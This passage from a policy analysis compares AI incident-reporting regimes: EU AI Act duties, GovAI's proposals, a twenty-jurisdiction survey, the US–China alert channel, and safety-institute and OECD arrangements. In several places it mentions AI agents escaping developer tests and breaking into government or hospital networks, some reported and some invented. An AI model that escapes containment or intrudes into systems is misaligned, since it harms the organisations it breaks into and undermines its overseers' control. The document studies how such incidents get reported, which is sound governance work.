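The AI Office has not accepted that it lacks authority. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies.

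*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. A containment report would have answered the second question at the start. Months after the breaches, the regulator with the strongest legal powers was still trying to find out whether anyone in Europe needed to be warned.

Another case suggests that notification is not yet routine. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report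 it.

### Where a report goes after the regulator receives it

Only one of these laws, the EU AI Act, requires a government to pass a report outside its own borders. Under Article 73(11), quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The notification follows the procedure in an EU product safety regulation, which uses a rapid-alert system to tell other member states about dangerous products. Regulators in Poland could therefore learn quite quickly of a fault in a hiring system in Spain.

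But no reports will be made through this route until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. The route is also designed for products on the market, so an agent that escapes from a developer's test is unlikely to be covered. Article 55 has no equivalent route. Under it, the developer reports to the AI Office, and to national authorities only "as appropriate". The Act does not require the AI Office to forward the report to the country where the victim is.

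| Who holds the report | Who else may learn of it | Is passing it on required? |
|---|---|---|
| National authority, Article 73 | The Commission, then other EU members | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| AI Office, Article 55 | EU members | No |
| AI Office or national authority | Regulators outside the EU | No, but Article 78(5) allows it under a confidentiality agreement |
| California | State officials and the federal government | No, but the law allows it |
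| US federal agencies | Foreign governments | The October practices create no such duty |
| Chinese authorities | Higher levels of the Chinese government | Yes for major incidents, but the rules do not mention other countries |

Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use Article 78(5), because the AI Office may soon have information that would help protect Americans. US laws would be less helpful in return. California can pass incident reports to federal officials, who may then tell an ally, but neither is required to do so. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of AI, since that information may matter most for national security.

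Chinese regulations from 2021 limit what other countries can learn about security flaws. A company that finds a flaw in its product must tell the government within two days, and nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. This makes a warning less likely to reach attackers, but it also means the Chinese government may know about a flaw well before foreign users do.

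Even a strict reporting deadline would have done little for Australia in the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. If the Code's five-day limit had applied, the AI Office would have heard by 17 August, 24 days before Services Australia received its email. The AI Office could then have told the Australian government if the two had a suitable confidentiality agreement, but no rule would have required it to. Requiring the developer to notify the victim directly would have been much simpler.

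### GovAI's proposals

GovAI mainly criticizes current regimes for how poorly they support learning, arguing that they do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. The EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons among developers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public has learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

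The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.
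7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

The second would settle most of the argument over Hugging Face. The third and seventh resemble aviation's accident investigations and safety recommendations. Safe harbours would deal with a problem Hoefer raises, which is that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. The Commission has taken a small step in this direction by clarifying in its guidance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

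Most of the proposals serve learning, but tracing agents would also help with containment, because the hospital's technicians would know whom to call if they found the intruder before state A's company did. None of the seven recommendations concerns notifying other governments. A lesson that a regulator shares with "the industry" may reach only the developers it supervises, and not a foreign victim.

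Arnold and Llerena also want broader reporting, but with relaxed deadlines for many events, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face. They suggest this could let companies concentrate on limiting the damage, with a simple notice first if necessary. The deadline for that first notice should depend mainly on whether the victim already knows about the attack. A relaxed deadline is reasonable for Hugging Face, which had detected the attack itself, but would have been a poor rule for Services Australia, which did not know that anyone had broken in.

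### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments would receive these reports rather than send them, and few require anyone to tell them about AI failures on their own territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of jurisdictions that are important as markets or regulators but host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

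They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting, of which only six set a defined clock:

- the EU's AI Act, the Digital Omnibus and the Code of Practice, with the staged deadlines described above
- two Indian cybersecurity guidelines, which allow six hours
- a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts, which allows 72 hours

The other provisions use words such as "promptly", leave the period to future rules or do not specify timing. Schwab and colleagues argue that whether a deadline exists matters more than how long it is, because without one there is no point at which a company has clearly broken the rule. Nineteen of the 27 provisions also specify no consequence for failing to report.

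Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Some jurisdictions instead require reports from banks, public bodies or online platforms, often through channels built for other purposes. An AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not trigger any of these duties.

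No jurisdiction in the survey has a binding duty to report near misses. The Code of Practice mentions them, but the developer decides whether they are important enough to change its account of a model's risks. South Korea's guidelines for financial companies are stricter and require a report based on concern alone that a serious incident may occur, but they are voluntary and cover only one industry.

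The survey's most important finding for learning-oriented reporting is that each duty covers only one organisation's own systems. No provision requires an authority to combine reports from different developers and look for shared failure modes. If three companies' agents each broke into a government website in a different country, three regulators could receive complete reports on time without any of them seeing the pattern.

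## What governments have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Most of the leading AI developers are in these two countries, so if the channel works, it could carry some of the most important AI warnings any government sends. But neither government has published much about how the channel will operate.

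### Two accounts of the September agreement

On 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). That was sensible, because a dispute over chips could otherwise delay an agreement on notification.

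Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. Their governments then published separate accounts, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI, which differs from the Chinese one in a few words:

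| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not say this. The difference is harmless if the two terms mean the same thing, but an official could read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced models. That would exclude incidents involving ordinary models, which can also break into a hospital's computers. The governments should agree on what the term covers before an incident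 occurs.

The word "next" implies that the two sides had already held an exchange. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying they held one during the September trade talks. That exchange was the first under that trade mechanism, though American and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Neither text commits either government to send anything, so each could comply by opening a line that nobody uses. In the remarks on AI that People's Daily Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports from his briefing, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, mentioned the dialogue but not the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two armed forces also plan a memorandum on crisis communication. The Chinese text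 lists it separately, which suggests that the AI channel will not run through the military.

### What Bessent added in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

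As described, the channel is for containment reports, since it includes no request for information about causes. Responsibility would fall on the model's country of origin. This works reasonably well when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but badly for openly released models, which are a large part of China's AI industry, because the Chinese government may learn of an incident after the victim does.

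Bessent expected the dialogue to serve a different purpose, with the two sides exchanging good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also presents the alert channel and the exchange of testing practices as separate plans.

Exchanging testing practices is closer to learning, but it does not require anyone to report an incident. After the invented hospital break-in, state A could advise other governments to give test agents a fixed list of permitted addresses without admitting what prompted the advice. Leaving out the incident makes the advice much easier to give, but also easier to ignore, because the recipients never hear what happened to a company that had no such list.

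The exchange of testing practices rests on the American account alone, since China's public summary does not list these topics.

### What is still unspecified

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found much the same in mid-November. Public statements still leave open:

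- who staffs the channel, and whether anybody answers at night
- which incidents are serious enough to report
- how soon a notice is due and what it must contain
- what either government should do after an alert

The threshold is probably the hardest of these to agree on. The original American proposal concerned threats to national security. The relatively minor Medicare breach might not have met that standard, though the agency still had repairs to make. A high threshold would keep trivial messages out of the channel, but it would also exclude many incidents where the recipient could do something useful.

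A government can also pass on only what it knows. The American incident-reporting practices are voluntary, and China's strictest reporting rules cover incidents on a company's own networks. If a developer takes a month to tell its government about a break-in abroad, as OpenAI took to tell Australia, that government's warning to other states will be a month late, however well staffed the channel is.

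Other countries do not benefit directly from the channel. Australia would have gained nothing from it in June, and neither government has promised to forward an alert to a third country whose systems are at risk.

### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" might simply be the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes.

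Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. The next day Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits how the two militaries use AI but does not require either country to report when something goes wrong.

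The leaders' meeting may have been the promised exchange, but it left little time to compare methods of testing AI models or decide who would answer a call from the other government. It lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

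Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China is willing to continue the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These positions conflict over global rules, but neither government has to give up its view to take part in a two-country alert channel.

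### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company escapes from a test and enters the network of an American power company. Technicians find it, and the US government has to decide whether China has attacked. Prompt notice from China could help the power company remove the agent, and could also prevent retaliation for something the Chinese government didn't order. Preventing retaliation matters far more between these two countries than between most others.

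In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes a similar case, citing Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A real attacker could also claim to have had an accident, so a notice that only denies intent proves nothing. The notice is more believable if it reveals something an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the name of every account the agent created and the location of every script it left behind. The recipient can check those details within hours.

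China has its own reasons to want such a channel. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor writes that Beijing fears American companies could build powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. China and the United States also both have frontier developers, so each can expect to receive warnings as well as send them, which makes reciprocity more plausible than between the United States and Australia.

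A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent for a narrow design. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could risk nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless. The agreement did not require either country to explain how the incident had happened.

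An AI version could be about as short:

- **Trigger:** a developer or its government has good reason to think that a model has entered, or is about to enter, important systems in the other country without permission.
- **Notice:** the affected systems, the signs of intrusion, whether the model is still active, and whom to call.
- **Sender's duty:** stop the model if possible, and preserve the logs.
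- **Recipient's duty:** acknowledge the notice at once, and do not treat it as an admission of an attack.

The reporting trigger has to allow for doubt, because a company may take weeks to become certain. This design requires little information that a rival could use to build better models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a similar starting point, which EconoTimes describes as limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details.

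### A 24- to 48-hour network of safety institutes

Another proposal would use the government bodies that test AI models, often called AI safety institutes. Ten members, including Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, formed an international network of these institutes in 2024. Under the proposal, institutes would alert one another to serious incidents within 24 to 48 hours.

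These institutes are attractive because they already employ people who understand the models. An official there who received a note about an agent's behaviour would know what to ask, whereas the staff who read the Services Australia mailbox had to work out whether the message was a hoax.

If OpenAI had told the American institute about the Medicare breach as soon as it documented it, a 48-hour limit starting then would have produced a warning by 14 August, 27 days before the company's email. The network would also have needed a way to pass the warning from Australia's institute to the agency that ran the website, because institutes that test models do not usually defend government servers.

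China was not among the founding members, so the network would complement the US–China channel, not replace it. Its members are mostly friendly governments, which should find it easier to agree on what to share. This is a reason to set a lower reporting threshold for the network than for a channel between rivals.

### Arrangements for sharing lessons

Singapore has proposed a voluntary trial for sharing AI failures and near misses. Including near misses would help fill the gap that Schwab and colleagues found in binding rules. The trial's success will depend on what contributors get in return. Aircraft pilots report to NASA partly because a report can protect them from a penalty. A developer or government that can read about everyone else's failures without describing its own has no similar reason to contribute.

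The OECD has concentrated on making reports comparable. Its common reporting framework has 29 criteria on matters such as what happened, who was harmed, how severely, and what kind of system was involved. Governments can adopt them while keeping their own laws. The framework addresses the coordination problem that Sidhu and colleagues identified, but it neither obliges anyone to report an incident nor reduces a government's fear of embarrassment.

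The OECD's form has 29 criteria, which is too many for a first-day notice, but a government could send a short notice first and complete the form later.

Public databases depend even less on governments. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anybody, and its editors organise them into incidents. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news coverage. Both are public goods, and they have avoided some of the free-riding problem by using information that others have already published.

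The main limitation of these databases is that they rely on news reports. Such a database could not have included the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it. Abraham and colleagues' study of self-driving cars suggests that news reports also tend to come too late for containment. The entries rarely contain what an investigator would learn from a company's logs, so they are better for showing that a kind of failure keeps happening than for explaining it.

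### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* on 30 November 2026. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The plan's incident disclosure looks closer to learning and oversight than to containment. The plan groups incidents with risks, which developers usually describe in periodic documents, and lists both alongside independent checks. The outline sets no deadline and names no contact point or recipient that could act on a warning, so a company might satisfy such a principle by publishing an honest account six months after an incident.

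This could change during the negotiations. Britain could add a sentence or two committing governments to warn any country whose systems an incident affects. Most G20 members have few other ways to hear about an incident in a foreign laboratory, so this commitment would be more valuable to them than to the United States or China.

American support for a compact is doubtful. Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A compact without the United States would leave out many of the companies whose incidents other governments most need to hear about. The administration may accept a promise to warn foreign victims more readily than independent checks, because it already accepts the idea of alerts between governments in its agreement with China.

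### Should an emergency channel carry routine reports?

Some people would like governments to exchange reports regularly, including lessons from minor incidents, so that the channel works when they need it. Officials who talk every month know whom to call, agree on what "serious" means, and can recognise a genuine message. Others argue that rivals will agree to send warnings but not to explain their failures, and may stay out if joining requires them to report causes.

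Experience between the United States and China partly supports the first argument. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior official in Beijing, and more practice might have helped. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Practice would have made no difference then, because the line worked and both sides knew whom to call.

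Tying an emergency channel to regular dialogue can also make it more fragile, because meetings are easy to cancel in a dispute and the channel may then disappear when it is most needed. In 2015 the United States and China set up a dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline attached. The dialogue met until 2017, then lapsed as relations worsened. In 2022 China cancelled several military meetings, including talks on safety at sea, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

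However, governments can practice using an alert channel without sharing sensitive information. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline tested it every hour, often with passages from literature. Governments could test an AI channel the same way, and occasionally run an exercise with an invented incident such as the hospital break-in. After a real alert, they could review how long the message took and whether the recipient understood it, without discussing why the model misbehaved.

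Some invented figures show why this compromise is attractive:

| Design | Chance that both governments join and stay | Chance that a warning then arrives in time | Chance that the design succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only, with no practice | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Warnings with regular drills | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Warnings with drills and reports on causes | 30% | 80% | 24% |

With these numbers, adding reports on causes would be worthwhile only if at least 66% of such agreements survived. That may be realistic among close allies, but probably not between the United States and China.

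The drills have to include the people who decide whether to send a warning as well as the operators. Sending a literary passage tests whether the line works, but not whether both governments would consider a stolen model an emergency. Exercises would reveal some of those disagreements with little effort.

The United States and China have in effect separated the two functions, since the channel is for alerts and the dialogue is for testing practices. Officials could still treat them as one package, but it would be safer to keep the channel open even if either side suspends the dialogue.

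### How the arrangements compare

The table lists these arrangements alongside the laws that require companies to report. It leaves out sector-specific rules, such as those in India and Brazil.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Status | First deadline | Content | What the recipient could do | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Across borders** | | | | | | |
| Duty to warn under *Corfu Channel* | A state to those at risk | Binding, but untested for AI | None fixed | A known danger | Avoid or limit the harm | Containment |
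| EU Article 73(11) | National authorities to the Commission, then other members | Binding from December 2027 | Immediately | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Restrict the system | Containment |
| EU Article 78(5) | EU regulators to foreign regulators | Permitted, not required | None | Confidential information | Depends on the information | Either |
| US–China channel | Each government to the other | Political agreement | None published | Serious incidents | Secure its systems, avoid retaliation | Containment |
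| US–China dialogue | Each government to the other | Political agreement | None | Risks, benefits and perhaps testing practices | Improve its own tests | Learning |
| Network of safety institutes | Institutes to one another | Proposal | 24–48 hours | Serious incidents | Alert the affected organisation | Containment |
| Singapore's pilot | Volunteers to other participants | Voluntary proposal | None binding | Failures and near misses | Prevent a repeat | Learning |
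| OECD framework | Any government or organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | None | 29 criteria | Compare incidents across countries | Learning |
| Public databases | Anyone to everyone | Voluntary | None | Mostly published accounts | Look for patterns | Learning |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Proposal | None announced | Risks and incidents | Press for changes, prevent a repeat | Apparently learning |
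| **Companies to authorities** | | | | | | |
| EU Article 55, with the Code | Developers to the AI Office | Binding; the Code is voluntary | 2–15 days | Event, then causes | Require changes to the model | Both |
| EU Article 73 | Suppliers to national authorities | Binding from December 2027 | 2–15 days | Event, then causes | Restrict the system | Both |
| California, ordinary report | Developers to the state | Binding | 15 days | Brief summary | Ask questions | Oversight |
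| California, urgent report | Developers to an appropriate authority | Binding | 24 hours | Imminent danger to life | Protect people | Containment |
| New York and Illinois | Developers to the state | Binding from 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | Ask questions | Oversight |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Providers to authorities | Binding | None in hours or days | Illegal content | Check the correction | Oversight |
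| Chinese cybersecurity rules | Network operators to authorities | Binding | 1–4 hours | Event, then causes | Limit harm inside China | Both |
| Chinese rules on security flaws | Suppliers to the government | Binding | 2 days | The flaw | Protect systems inside China | Both |
| US federal practices | Developers to federal agencies | Voluntary | None with legal force | Event and causes, including near misses | Warn others, ask for changes | Both |

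Of the ten cross-border arrangements, five lean towards learning, four lean towards containment, and one could serve either purpose. But all five that lean towards learning are voluntary, political or still proposals. The only two duties between states are for containment. One applies within the EU from December 2027, and the other comes from a case about naval mines.

Companies' duties are different. Five of the nine rows combine containment with learning, usually through staged reporting; three are mainly for oversight; and one is purely for containment. Companies are therefore already required, or at least encouraged, to write down much of what a foreign government would want to read, but in most cases no rule requires the authority that receives this information to pass it on.
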